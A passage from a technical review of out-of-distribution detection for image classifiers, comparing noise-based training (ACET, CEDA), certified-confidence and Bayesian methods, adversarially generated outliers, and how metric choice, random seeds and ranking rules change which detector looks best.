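The blur replaces fine grain with larger blobs, which gives the noise more of the low-frequency structure of real images. It also removes most of the contrast. A 2.5-pixel filter leaves only about 11% of the original variation in independent random values, so the picture would be almost plain grey without the stretching.

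The MNIST network is a LeNet, a small convolutional network, and the other three are ResNets. All four train for 100 passes over the data with random crops, and the CIFAR networks also train on mirrored images. All three methods use the same weight decay. Hein and colleagues included it in plain training because it reduces overconfidence by itself, and a baseline without it would have been too easy to beat.

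### Results on the four training sets

The run tests the MNIST classifier on Fashion-MNIST, the handwritten letters of EMNIST, and greyscale versions of CIFAR-10. It tests the SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers on each other's datasets, classroom photographs from LSUN, and an ImageNet subset without classes similar to those of CIFAR-10. It doesn't pair MNIST with SVHN, which avoids their shared digit classes. The run covers seven of the 12 possible ordered pairs of the four datasets.

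| Classifier | Test outliers | AUROC, plain | AUROC, CEDA | AUROC, ACET | MMC, plain | MMC, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 0.972 | 0.994 | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.239 |
| MNIST | EMNIST letters | 0.883 | 0.895 | 0.912 | 0.821 | 0.752 |
| MNIST | Grey CIFAR-10 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.492 | 0.101 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.938 | 0.960 | 0.973 | 0.732 | 0.435 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.935 | 0.959 | 0.971 | 0.730 | 0.414 |
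| SVHN | LSUN classrooms | 0.945 | 0.984 | 0.997 | 0.722 | 0.148 |
| SVHN | ImageNet subset | 0.939 | 0.955 | 0.977 | 0.725 | 0.368 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.850 | 0.978 | 0.981 | 0.800 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.856 | 0.850 | 0.852 | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN classrooms | 0.872 | 0.864 | 0.858 | 0.738 | 0.745 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset | 0.858 | 0.853 | 0.859 | 0.757 | 0.744 |
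| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.710 | 0.874 | 0.912 | 0.570 | 0.234 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.718 | 0.711 | 0.720 | 0.560 | 0.530 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN classrooms | 0.690 | 0.678 | 0.698 | 0.592 | 0.554 |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet subset | 0.744 | 0.749 | 0.752 | 0.531 | 0.492 |

Both methods help the digit classifiers on every test dataset. For the CIFAR classifiers, they greatly improve detection of house numbers (SVHN) but barely improve detection of photographs. ACET raises the CIFAR-10 classifier's average AUROC over the four datasets by almost 0.03. Without SVHN, ACET lowers that average from 0.862 to 0.856, so a benchmark that left SVHN out would have shown no benefit from training this classifier on noise.

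Smoothness may explain the pattern. Blurred noise and enlarged house numbers both vary less from pixel to pixel than photographs of animals do, so a CIFAR network trained to give low confidence on the noise may also give low confidence on the house numbers. Images of classrooms and CIFAR-100 objects have the same kind of fine detail as CIFAR-10 images, and training on noise does not expose the network to unfamiliar photographs.

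EMNIST is the hardest test for MNIST, partly because some letters look exactly like digits. If the letters "o" and "i" were indistinguishable from 0 and 1 and all 26 letters were equally common, the highest possible score under the overlap formula would be 0.96. ACET's 0.912 is about 0.05 below that limit, compared with about 0.09 below a perfect score of 1.

Accuracy barely changed. With ACET, test error fell from 8.87% to 8.44% on CIFAR-10 and rose from 31.97% to 32.24% on CIFAR-100. The largest increase was with CEDA on CIFAR-100, from 31.97% to 32.74%.

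### When MMC falls and AUROC doesn't rise

With CIFAR-10 as outliers for the CIFAR-100 classifier, ACET lowers MMC on the outliers from 0.560 to 0.530, but AUROC rises only from 0.718 to 0.720, and FPR95 worsens slightly, from 0.856 to 0.860. The network also becomes less confident on the CIFAR-100 test images, where MMC falls from 0.751 to 0.728, so the gap between the two averages widens by only 0.007.

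A method can improve MMC while worsening AUROC. On classroom photographs, CEDA lowers the CIFAR-100 classifier's MMC from 0.592 to 0.581, which is an improvement, but also lowers its AUROC from 0.690 to 0.678. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, by contrast, ACET cuts the outlier MMC from 0.800 to 0.263 while the in-distribution MMC stays at about 0.95, so the classifier has become less confident specifically about house numbers.

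### Searching for noise that fools the network

Hein and colleagues also tested adversarial noise. They made it by using the 200-step search to search for an image within 0.3 of each noise image that the model classifies confidently. The resulting images still look like noise to a person. The table gives AUROC on ordinary and adversarial noise.

| Classifier | Noise, plain | Noise, CEDA | Noise, ACET | Adversarial, plain | Adversarial, CEDA | Adversarial, ACET |
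|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.031 | 0.998 | 0.992 |
| SVHN | 0.943 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.004 | 0.062 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.827 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.672 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.015 | 0.998 |

On ordinary noise, the CIFAR-10 network trained with CEDA has an average confidence of 0.100, the lowest possible, but the search finds nearby images on which its average confidence is 0.985. CEDA and ACET are almost indistinguishable on ordinary noise and on most of the image datasets, so without this test there would be little reason to accept ACET's slower training. MNIST is an exception, since CEDA is already robust there and scores slightly higher than ACET.

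The search can fail even when a confident noise image exists. On CIFAR-100, it either reached 100% confidence or made no progress. If a network's probabilities are almost constant around an image, their gradient gives the search no useful direction. Some of ACET's near-perfect scores may therefore come from searches that got stuck.

ACET also lowered confidence on adversarial versions of the in-distribution test images, although it had never trained on such images. For CIFAR-10, the MMC on these images fell from 1.000 to 0.633, and the AUROC for distinguishing them from unaltered images rose from 0.034 to 0.512. Because their content is familiar, these images test resistance to tampering more than outlier detection.

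### How far the run supports its conclusions

The run follows both of its rules, since its noise comes from training images and random numbers, and it uses the same $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$ for all four classifiers and every test dataset. But the test noise is generated the same way as the training noise, so the perfect scores on ordinary noise are for new samples of a kind already used in training. Adversarial noise is a harder test, although it also starts from noise generated this way and uses the same box of 0.3 as ACET's training.

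The main comparison includes only plain training, CEDA and ACET, so it can't show how ODIN or the methods of Lee and colleagues would rank under the same rules. Hein and colleagues also don't report the spread over repeated runs, so the changes of a few thousandths on the photographic pairs could easily be due to chance.

### The wider comparison

In *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, Meinke and Hein (2019) supplied much of the missing comparison. They evaluated each method with a single setting on all the test datasets, and used Tiny Images wherever a method needed outliers for training or tuning. The table gives AUROC. "GAN" is Lee and colleagues' method with generated outliers, and CCU is the method the paper proposes.

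| Method | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 against SVHN | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, plain training | 0.958 | 0.873 | 0.788 | 0.786 |
| ODIN | 0.967 | 0.875 | 0.813 | 0.795 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.915 | 0.828 | 0.775 | 0.599 |
| GAN | 0.839 | 0.829 | 0.759 | 0.693 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.988 | 0.953 | 0.935 | 0.816 |
| ACET around Tiny Images | 0.937 | 0.869 | 0.739 | 0.772 |
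| ACET around uniform noise | 0.828 | 0.853 | 0.846 | 0.770 |
| CCU | 0.982 | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.802 |

With one shared setting, ODIN still beats MSP on all four pairs, but by no more than 0.025. The Mahalanobis detector does worse than MSP on all four. Meinke and Hein write that ACET, the GAN method and ODIN clearly outperform the baseline, which is wrong for CIFAR-10, where the GAN method does worse than plain training on all six test datasets and ACET does worse on five. The GAN comparison isn't quite fair, because that method used a different type of network with a CIFAR-10 test error of 11.7%, against 5.6% for the plain one.

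Outlier exposure and CCU have the best results throughout, but they were trained on Tiny Images, the source of both CIFAR sets. Their results between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 therefore don't meet the noise-only run's standard of no access to test outliers.

In the original experiment, ACET raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.850 to 0.981. Here, ACET trained on noise scores 0.828 and plain training scores 0.958. The plain network's score rose by 0.108 between the two papers, nearly as much as the 0.131 gain from ACET in the original experiment.

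Meinke and Hein probably also changed the noise by leaving out the blur. They describe the training images for this version as uniform noise, and it reaches only 0.912 on the blurred noise that the original ACET detected perfectly. If so, the original gain on SVHN may have depended on how the noise looked, as expected from the smoothness explanation. On CIFAR-100, noise training still improved detection of SVHN, but by 0.058 instead of 0.202.

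### Guaranteeing low confidence

CCU, short for Certified Certain Uncertainty, avoids depending on a search. Like the ideal solution of the confidence loss, its output mixes the classifier's probabilities with equal probabilities for all classes. The weight on the classifier is now an explicit ratio of densities:

$$q(x)=\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)+p_{\text{out}}(x)} .$$

The densities $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are each a mixture of 100 bell-shaped components, with $p_{\text{in}}$ fitted to in-distribution images and $p_{\text{out}}$ to Tiny Images. Training keeps every outlier component at least twice as wide as the widest in-distribution component, so $p_{\text{out}}$ falls more slowly with distance. Far from the data, $q$ therefore goes to zero regardless of the ReLU network's output.

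In one dimension, let the in-distribution and outlier densities be normal, both centred at 0, with standard deviations 1 and 2 respectively. Then $q$ is 0.67 at the centre, 0.31 at distance 2 and 0.005 at distance 4. With ten classes and a completely certain classifier, the confidence at distance 4 is 0.1 + 0.005 × 0.9, or about 0.104.

The same formula bounds the confidence over a whole region. For every image within a radius $R$ of a given one, Meinke and Hein assume the worst case, in which the in-distribution centres are $R$ closer and the outlier centres $R$ further away. Around each of 200 uniform noise images, they found the largest region in which CCU's confidence can't exceed 1.1 times the uniform value, or 11% with ten classes. They then searched these regions for images to which the other methods would give high confidence, with 500 steps and 50 restarts for each.

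The search around each noise image succeeded if it found an image that the detector scored as more in-distribution than the median in-distribution image. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded every time against MSP, ODIN, the Mahalanobis detector and outlier exposure, and never against ACET trained around Tiny Images. Against ACET trained around uniform noise, it succeeded 64.5% of the time on CIFAR-10, where the detector's AUROC was 0.359, and 96.5% of the time on CIFAR-100.

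These regions have a different shape from ACET's box because the distance accounts for how pixels vary together. A network can therefore withstand the search it was trained against but fail against another that starts from the same kind of noise. The guarantee also has a drawback, since CCU gives 529 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images a confidence below 11%.

In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) moved the guarantee to a box around each outlier. They use interval bound propagation, which calculates the lowest and highest value each unit in the network could take for any input in the box. If a value lies between 0.2 and 0.4 and the next layer multiplies it by −2, the result must lie between −0.8 and −0.4. Carrying these ranges through to the output gives an upper limit on the confidence without searching the box.

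### Being uncertain about the weights

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, reused the four training sets, MMC and AUROC to test a different repair. They leave the trained network alone and replace the weights of its last layer with a normal distribution centred on the trained values. For two classes, with features $h(x)$, mean weights $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the confidence is approximately

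$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-|z(x)|}},\qquad z(x)=\frac{\mu^\top h(x)}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}\,h(x)^\top\Sigma\,h(x)}} .$$

Far from the data, the numerator and the square root both grow in proportion to the distance, so $z$ approaches a constant and the confidence stays below 1, though it can still be high. With a single feature $h$, a mean weight of 2 and a variance of 0.5, the confidence is 0.86 at $h=1$ and approaches 0.99 far away. A variance of 8 lowers the distant limit to 0.76, but it also reduces the confidence at $h=1$ to 0.73. The variance of the prior distribution controls this trade-off, and Kristiadi and colleagues followed both rules by choosing it with in-distribution validation images and uniform noise.

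| Classifier | Test outliers | MMC, plain | MMC, Bayesian last layer | AUROC, plain | AUROC, Bayesian last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.625 | 0.459 | 0.958 | 0.964 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.535 | 0.427 | 0.788 | 0.804 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.704 | 0.434 | 0.954 | 0.972 |
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform noise multiplied by 2,000 | 0.987 | 0.174 | 0.109 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial noise in the valid range | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.000 | 0.091 |

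The repair works very well on the problem described in the theorem but barely changes the benchmark results. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, MMC falls by 0.166 while AUROC rises by only 0.006, because in-distribution confidence falls too. Adversarial noise still fools the repaired network, even though it was generated against the plain one. The repair also failed on distant noise for MNIST, where AUROC was only 0.096, but applying it to all the layers raised AUROC to 0.973.

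ACET and the Bayesian layer complement each other on CIFAR-10. In the same study, an ACET network alone scored 0.831 on adversarial noise in the valid range and 0.000 on distant noise. Adding the Bayesian last layer barely changed the adversarial score, at 0.832, and raised the distant score to 1.000.

Later theoretical work has also covered only distant inputs. The follow-up by Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, makes the variance of the output grow with the cube of the distance instead of the square. The denominator of $z$ then outgrows the numerator, so the confidence falls to uniform. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) proves that other uncertainty measures, including several that combine the outputs of multiple ReLU networks, also approach fixed values for distant inputs.

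The region argument is also used outside image benchmarks. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), which predicts how single cells respond to interventions, uses it to show that the evidence behind a prediction vanishes far from the training data. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) warns that people often overstate the scope of such results and stresses that the theorem is about ReLU networks.

### Searching for the worst house number

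Noise images that receive high confidence reveal real defects, but a camera is unlikely to produce such images. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, search among more plausible outliers. They use a generator $g$ that turns a short list of numbers $z$ into an image. One version rotates, shifts, scales and shears a given SVHN image, another changes its colours, and a third is a generative network, StyleGAN2, that produces new house numbers from 64 values. The detectors never train on these images, so the search gives them no access to test outliers.

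Let $s(x)$ be a detector's outlier score, with low values for images it considers familiar. The search draws samples from

$$p(z)\propto e^{-s(g(z))/T},$$

which favours images that fool the detector. At each step it proposes a small random change to $z$. It always accepts a change that lowers the score and sometimes accepts one that raises it, which helps it escape from dead ends. With $T=1$, it accepts an increase of 1 with probability 0.37. Yoon and colleagues ran 5,000 such searches of 2,000 steps each and kept the most familiar-looking image from each one.

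The table gives AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset. "Small pixel changes" alter each value by at most 0.01.

| Detector | Original SVHN | Small pixel changes | Rotation, shift, scale, shear | Colour changes | Generated house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEDA | 0.987 | 0.690 | 0.636 | 0.912 | 0.435 |
| ACET | 0.966 | 0.905 | 0.753 | 0.868 | 0.425 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.997 | 0.566 | 0.751 | 0.953 | 0.620 |
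| Mahalanobis, tuned on SVHN | 0.993 | 0.581 | 0.747 | 0.484 | 0.169 |
| CSI | 0.998 | 0.630 | 0.940 | 0.992 | 0.893 |

Three of these detectors are within 0.005 of each other on the original images but more than 0.7 apart on the generated ones. ACET resists small pixel changes much better than CEDA, as its training would suggest, but has no advantage on generated house numbers. CSI does well under geometric and colour changes, probably because its training used similar ones. The CEDA and ACET networks here were trained on Tiny Images, so their results don't show how versions trained only on noise would do.

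These AUROC values aren't comparable with ordinary ones. Suppose a random variation of a house number looks more familiar than a given CIFAR-10 image one time in a thousand, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.999. The most familiar of 2,000 independent variations would look more familiar than that image about 86% of the time, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.14. The steps of a real search aren't independent, but a low AUROC after a long search can still come from a very rare mistake.

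StyleGAN2 also produced some images that looked like noise instead of house numbers when the search gave it unusual settings. Yoon and colleagues kept them because they were clearly not CIFAR-10 images either. Some of the failures in the last column may therefore be cases of the old problem of confident predictions on noise.

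## Choosing the score, repeating the runs and ranking the methods

Once a detector has scored every test image, the experimenter must reduce those scores to one number, decide how many networks to train, and combine results across datasets. These choices can change which method ranks first even if the data and tuning stay the same.

### Two quantities called FPR95

In the eight-image example from the opening section, FPR95 is 0.5 if the in-distribution images are the positives and 0.75 if the outliers are. The two versions of FPR95 can also rank detectors in opposite orders. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, simulated the scores of nine imaginary detectors, two of which have the same AUROC of 0.847. With outliers as the positives, the second of these two looks better, with an FPR95 of 0.463 against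 0.608. With in-distribution images as the positives, the first looks much better, with 0.465 against 0.801. The researchers found both conventions in published work, as well as papers that don't define the positive class.

Published results for MSP on CIFAR-10 against SVHN can be hard to compare. *Neuron Activation Coverage* (2023), which follows the OpenOOD suite, lists an AUROC of 0.915 and an FPR95 of 0.258. *DAVIS* (2026) lists a slightly better AUROC, 0.924, but a much worse FPR95, 0.604. The classifiers differ, but a likely explanation is that the two papers treat different images as the positives. With in-distribution images as the positives, Lee and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 0.675 at an AUROC of 0.899, which is much closer to the *DAVIS* results.

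The same quantity also has several names. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues, 2025) reports "TPR5", the share of outliers caught when the detector flags 5% of in-distribution images. This equals one minus FPR95 with in-distribution images as the positives, so a TPR5 of 0.72 means an FPR95 of 0.28.

A user can set the threshold for that version of FPR95 before seeing any outliers, because it depends only on in-distribution images. If outliers are the positives, the threshold changes with each test dataset. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues argue for a single threshold across all datasets, and their results for an ODIN detector on CIFAR-10 show that a changing threshold can hide a high error rate on a particular dataset. At the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, ODIN missed 4.3% of Tiny ImageNet images but 50.9% of SVHN images. With a threshold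 picked for SVHN, it would have missed 18.5% of SVHN images and rejected 18.5% of CIFAR-10 images.

### A measure of how far apart the scores are

AUROC does not measure how far apart scores are. A detector that gives every in-distribution image a score of 0.50 and every outlier 0.51 has a perfect AUROC, but a slightly misplaced threshold would make it miss every outlier or flag every in-distribution image. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), which penalises poor separation between the two groups' scores. Scores must lie between 0 and 1, with high values for outliers. At every threshold $t$, the experimenter records the share of in-distribution images above it (false alarms) and the share of outliers at or below it (misses), then averages the areas under the two resulting curves. A perfect detector has an AUTC of 0, and a random detector gets 0.5.

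Both areas have a simple form. Write $u$ for the outlier score and a bar for an average. Then

$$\int_0^1 P(u_{\text{in}}>t)\,dt=\bar u_{\text{in}},\qquad \int_0^1 P(u_{\text{out}}\le t)\,dt=1-\bar u_{\text{out}},\qquad \text{AUTC}=\frac{1-(\bar u_{\text{out}}-\bar u_{\text{in}})}{2}.$$

AUTC is therefore the gap between two averages, rescaled. If the outlier score is one minus the confidence, the gap is the in-distribution MMC minus the outlier MMC. In the eight-image example, these are 0.86 and 0.64, so the AUTC is 0.39. The same formula converts Hein and colleagues' MMC values for CIFAR-10 against SVHN to an AUTC of about 0.43 for ordinary training and 0.16 for ACET.

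Humblot-Renaux and colleagues showed that AUTC can disagree with AUROC by drawing score distributions for two imaginary models on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The first model has an AUROC of 99.0% and an AUTC of 27.1%, and the second has an AUROC of 98.5% and an AUTC of 20.9%. The first ranks the images slightly better, but the second has the better (lower) AUTC because its average scores for the two datasets are 0.58 apart, compared with 0.46 for the first.

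AUROC and AUTC also ranked two real models differently. On CIFAR-10 against Tiny ImageNet, ODIN had a higher AUROC than SNGP (0.991 against 0.974) but a worse AUTC (0.336 against 0.264, where lower is better). SNGP is a network whose last layer approximates a Gaussian process.

The ODIN result also shows the main weakness of AUTC, which is that rescaling the scores changes it. At a temperature of 1000, ODIN's raw scores for ten classes all lie just above 0.1, so its AUTC would be almost exactly 0.5 unless the experimenter first stretched them over the range from 0 to 1. The result then depends partly on how the scores are stretched. In the eight-image example, squaring the confidences improves AUTC from 0.39 to 0.35 without changing their order. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity. AUTC seems better suited to comparing classifiers that all use plain confidence than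 to comparing detectors with different kinds of score.

### Matching the score to the use

| What someone does with the detector's output | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| Reads the confidence as a number, for example to weigh the cost of an error | MMC on outliers, next to MMC on in-distribution images |
| Sorts images so that a reviewer sees the most suspicious first | AUROC |
| Sets an alarm that may reject 5% of familiar images | FPR95 with in-distribution images as the positives |
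| Has to catch 95% of one known kind of outlier | FPR95 with outliers as the positives |
| Sets a rough threshold on plain confidence with little data | AUTC, plus both error rates at one fixed threshold |

None of these scores depends on how common outliers are, although this matters a great deal to users. Suppose 1% of incoming images are outliers, and a detector catches 80% of them while flagging 5% of familiar images. Out of 10,000 images, it correctly flags 80 and wrongly flags 495, so only 14% of the images it flags are outliers. The area under the precision-recall curve reflects this only if the test set has a realistic share of outliers.

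The experimenter also has to decide whether misclassified in-distribution images count. An image of a cat that the classifier labels as a dog is still in-distribution, so AUROC rewards a detector for accepting it. For a classifier with accuracy $a$, the overall AUROC is exactly

$$A=a\,A_{\text{correct}}+(1-a)\,A_{\text{wrong}},$$

where the two terms on the right compare outliers with correctly and wrongly labelled images. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, measured both for detectors on ImageNet classifiers. MSP averaged 0.907 on correctly labelled images and 0.677 on wrongly labelled ones. For the nearest-neighbour detector (KNN), the figures were 0.891 and 0.840. MSP therefore wins if only correct images count, and KNN wins if all of them do. A system that should refuse to label any image it would get wrong has little reason to penalise MSP for its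 low confidence on misclassified cats.

### Changing only the random seed

Training a network uses random numbers to set the initial weights and the order of the images, and a seed determines those numbers. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, noticed that published methods often beat the previous best by very little. In the first version of OpenOOD, the best detector led the second by between 0.001 and 0.025 AUROC on eight benchmarks. Szyc and colleagues then trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 ten times, changing only the seed. Accuracy stayed near 92.7%, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points.

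The table shows five of the seven detectors tested. "Range" is the highest AUROC minus the lowest across the ten networks. The energy score is a smooth version of the largest logit.

| Detector | SVHN, mean | SVHN, range | SVHN, ranks | CIFAR-100, mean | CIFAR-100, range | CIFAR-100, ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.858 | 0.033 | 1–3 | 0.859 | 0.013 | 3 |
| Largest logit | 0.844 | 0.048 | 1–5 | 0.877 | 0.013 | 2 |
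| Energy | 0.843 | 0.048 | 2–6 | 0.878 | 0.013 | 1 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.783 | 0.230 | 4–7 | 0.639 | 0.215 | 4–6 |
| KNN | 0.768 | 0.500 | 1–7 | 0.643 | 0.241 | 4–7 |

With SVHN as the outliers, KNN was the best of the seven detectors with one seed and the worst with another. With CIFAR-100 as the outliers, the top three places were the same in all ten runs, so a near pair can give a stable ranking even when a far pair doesn't. Szyc and colleagues suggest that detectors such as KNN and the Mahalanobis detector vary more because they have to model a space of about 2,000 feature dimensions from 5,000 images per class. The classifier only needs well-placed boundaries, which many different arrangements of the features allow.

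KNN isn't always this unstable. In the OpenOOD results that *Neuron Activation Coverage* lists, KNN reaches 0.927 on the same pair, with a standard deviation of only 0.003 over three networks. Those networks are ResNet-18s with about 95% accuracy, whereas Szyc and colleagues mostly used the much deeper ResNet-152. Three runs could miss a rare failure, but they would be unlikely to give a standard deviation of 0.003 if the true value were 0.149, as in the ten-seed experiment.

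The sample of outlier images used for testing affects the score far less than the training seed does. Across 100 random draws of 10,000 SVHN images, the standard deviation of MSP's AUROC was 0.002, compared with 0.011 across seeds. Adding test images therefore does little to make a comparison more reliable if only one network has been trained.

The first version of OpenOOD also used one training run, and version 1.5 uses three. If two detectors have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ over $n$ independent runs each, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

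$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{n}} .$$

On far outliers for CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues report 0.9348 ± 0.0024 for VIM, which combines the logits with a measure of how unusual the features are, and 0.9296 ± 0.0014 for KNN. VIM's lead of 0.0052 is 3.2 standard errors. On far outliers for CIFAR-100, RMDS, a modified Mahalanobis detector, also leads KNN by 0.0052, but the spreads are larger, at 0.0042 and 0.0017, so the gap is only 2.0 standard errors. With three runs each, a difference needs to be about 2.8 standard errors before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so only VIM's lead is convincing.

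Detecting a small difference between two detectors takes many runs. If each detector's results have a standard deviation of 0.011 across runs, as MSP's did in the ten-seed experiment, an experimenter needs about 19 networks per detector to have an 80% chance of confirming a true difference of 0.01. Testing both detectors on the same networks and analysing the differences takes fewer runs if their results tend to rise and fall together.

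### Architecture, checkpoint and training recipe

The name "ResNet" does not fully specify a network, because people modify the architecture in different ways for small images. Szyc and colleagues trained three public implementations of a roughly 100-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. Accuracy ranged from 92.9% to 94.5%, but the AUROC of the largest-logit detector on SVHN ranged from 0.701 to 0.890. KNN was the best detector with two implementations and came fourth with the other.

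The choice of checkpoint, the saved state of the network used for testing, had a similar effect. Late in training, accuracy barely changed from one pass over the data to the next, but the AUROC on SVHN fluctuated enough to reorder the detectors. An experimenter who picks the checkpoint by looking at SVHN results has in effect tuned on SVHN. Zhang and colleagues select the best checkpoint using validation images that include outliers from Tiny ImageNet, so the description of tuning should also cover how the checkpoint was chosen.

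Data augmentation, the random alteration of training images, produced the largest reversal. With small rotations and shifts, the energy detector beat MSP on SVHN by 0.920 to 0.905. With MixUp, which trains on blends of two images, the energy detector scored 0.291 and MSP scored 0.886. Each result comes from a single network, so the seed may account for part of the difference, but the energy detector's score varied by at most 0.05 in the ten-seed experiment.

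Krumpl and colleagues studied training recipes on a much larger scale, with 56 ImageNet classifiers, 21 detectors and eight outlier datasets. All the classifiers are ResNet-50s, so architecture can't explain the results. The type of outlier accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC. The interaction between classifier and detector accounted for another 21%, meaning that changing the training recipe helped some detectors and hurt others. This interaction explained much more of the variation than the average quality of either the detector or the classifier.

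Several of the strongest detectors, including ReAct and ASH, performed at or near their best on the standard ResNet-50, the network on which researchers usually develop such methods. Training recipes with aggressive regularisation narrow the range of the logits and make the features sparser, which undermines detectors that rely on the standard pattern. Average AUROC rose with classification accuracy up to 76%, the accuracy of the standard network, then fell slightly for more accurate networks.

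The closest equivalent for the CIFAR datasets is Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025). They trained VGG-13, an older convolutional network, from scratch and fine-tuned a vision transformer, with five seeds for each setup. They compared 22 detectors and reported statistically tied winners as a group. On VGG-13, the energy and largest-logit detectors won most often on near outliers, while detectors based on distances and angles between features did better on far ones. On the transformer, the winners for more distant outliers were mostly detectors that reconstruct an image's features from the main patterns in the training features.

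The main score measures how errors build up as a system accepts more images, and it leaves out misclassified in-distribution images when testing outlier detection. When the analysis was repeated with FPR95, the winner under the main score was still in the top group in 83% of 48 cases, but the average size of that group grew from 2.5 detectors to 4.1. Using FPR95 mostly made the comparison less decisive rather than changing the winners.

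Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to predict, without any outliers, which detectors would suit a new network, using eight measurements of how tightly its features cluster by class. After learning from VGG-13 networks, the method picked about eight of the 22 detectors for each ResNet-18. The best detector on this shortlist was 55% to 80% closer to the best of all 22 than the strongest single fixed choice was. This comparison favors the shortlist because its best detector is chosen in hindsight. A random shortlist of the same size achieved 54% to 81% of this improvement. The measurements are informative, but a user with no outliers would still have to choose among about eight detectors.

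### Cross-validation with outliers

Repeating everything on new random splits of the data would show how far a result depends on the split, but it takes a lot of training. DCV-ROOD, the proposal by Urrea-Castaño and colleagues, adapts cross-validation to the problem:

1. Divide the in-distribution images into $k$ parts with the same mix of classes.
2. Divide the outlier *classes* into $k$ groups, so that no class appears in two groups.
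3. Train on all the in-distribution parts but one. If the method uses training outliers, include all the outlier groups but one.
4. Test on the remaining part and group, and repeat until each has served as the test data once.

To check the procedure, they built a reference from 100 random splits, using eight detectors and 11 dataset pairs that include CIFAR and MNIST but not SVHN. In the reference, 19 of the 28 pairs of detectors differed significantly on TPR5. They repeated the cross-validation ten times. On average, it found each of these 19 differences in 9.8 of the ten repetitions, and it reported a difference for each of the other nine pairs in two. Most of these apparent false alarms are not very worrying, because 15 of the 18 came from two pairs of detectors that only just missed significance in the reference (p = 0.059 and 0.074).

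With five folds, the procedure needs five training runs instead of 100. But any two of the five training sets share three-quarters of their images, so the spread between folds can understate the real uncertainty.

Step 3 doesn't meet the strict protocol when a method trains on outliers. A CIFAR-10 classifier tested on one-fifth of the CIFAR-100 classes has trained on the other four-fifths as outliers, so it has seen images from the same dataset as the test images. The networks in this experiment had also been pretrained on ImageNet, which contains all the classes of Tiny ImageNet, one of the outlier datasets. The procedure can still reproduce the reference, because the reference has the same two problems.

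### Averages, wins and worst cases

Even with enough runs, the rule for combining datasets can determine which method ranks first. *Neuron Activation Coverage* lists far-outlier results for OpenOOD's three CIFAR-10 networks, and *WeiPer* (2024) lists near-outlier results for the same networks. The table shows the average AUROC of two detectors.

| Test outliers | VIM | KNN |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.948 | 0.943 |
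| SVHN | 0.945 | 0.927 |
| Textures | 0.952 | 0.932 |
| Places365 | 0.895 | 0.918 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.878 | 0.897 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.896 | 0.916 |

Six reasonable rules give three different answers.

| Rule | VIM | KNN | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of wins, far datasets | 3 | 1 | VIM |
| Mean AUROC, far datasets | 0.935 | 0.930 | VIM |
| Lowest AUROC, far datasets | 0.895 | 0.918 | KNN |
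| Mean FPR95, far datasets, outliers as positives | 0.251 | 0.243 | KNN |
| Number of wins, all six | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| Mean AUROC, all six | 0.919 | 0.922 | KNN |

VIM also has a lower FPR95 than KNN on three of the four far datasets. Its average is higher only because of Places365, where its FPR95 is 0.414 and KNN's is 0.304. OpenOOD removes the Places365 images known to show CIFAR-10 classes, but any that remain would affect the ranking under two of the rules for far datasets.

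A plain average across datasets suits a user who expects to see them in equal proportions, which few users do. The worst case suits someone who doesn't know which outliers will turn up, although it makes the result depend on a single dataset. Counting wins, as Tajwar and colleagues did on their 16 pairs, gives a lead of 0.001 the same weight as a lead of 0.1.

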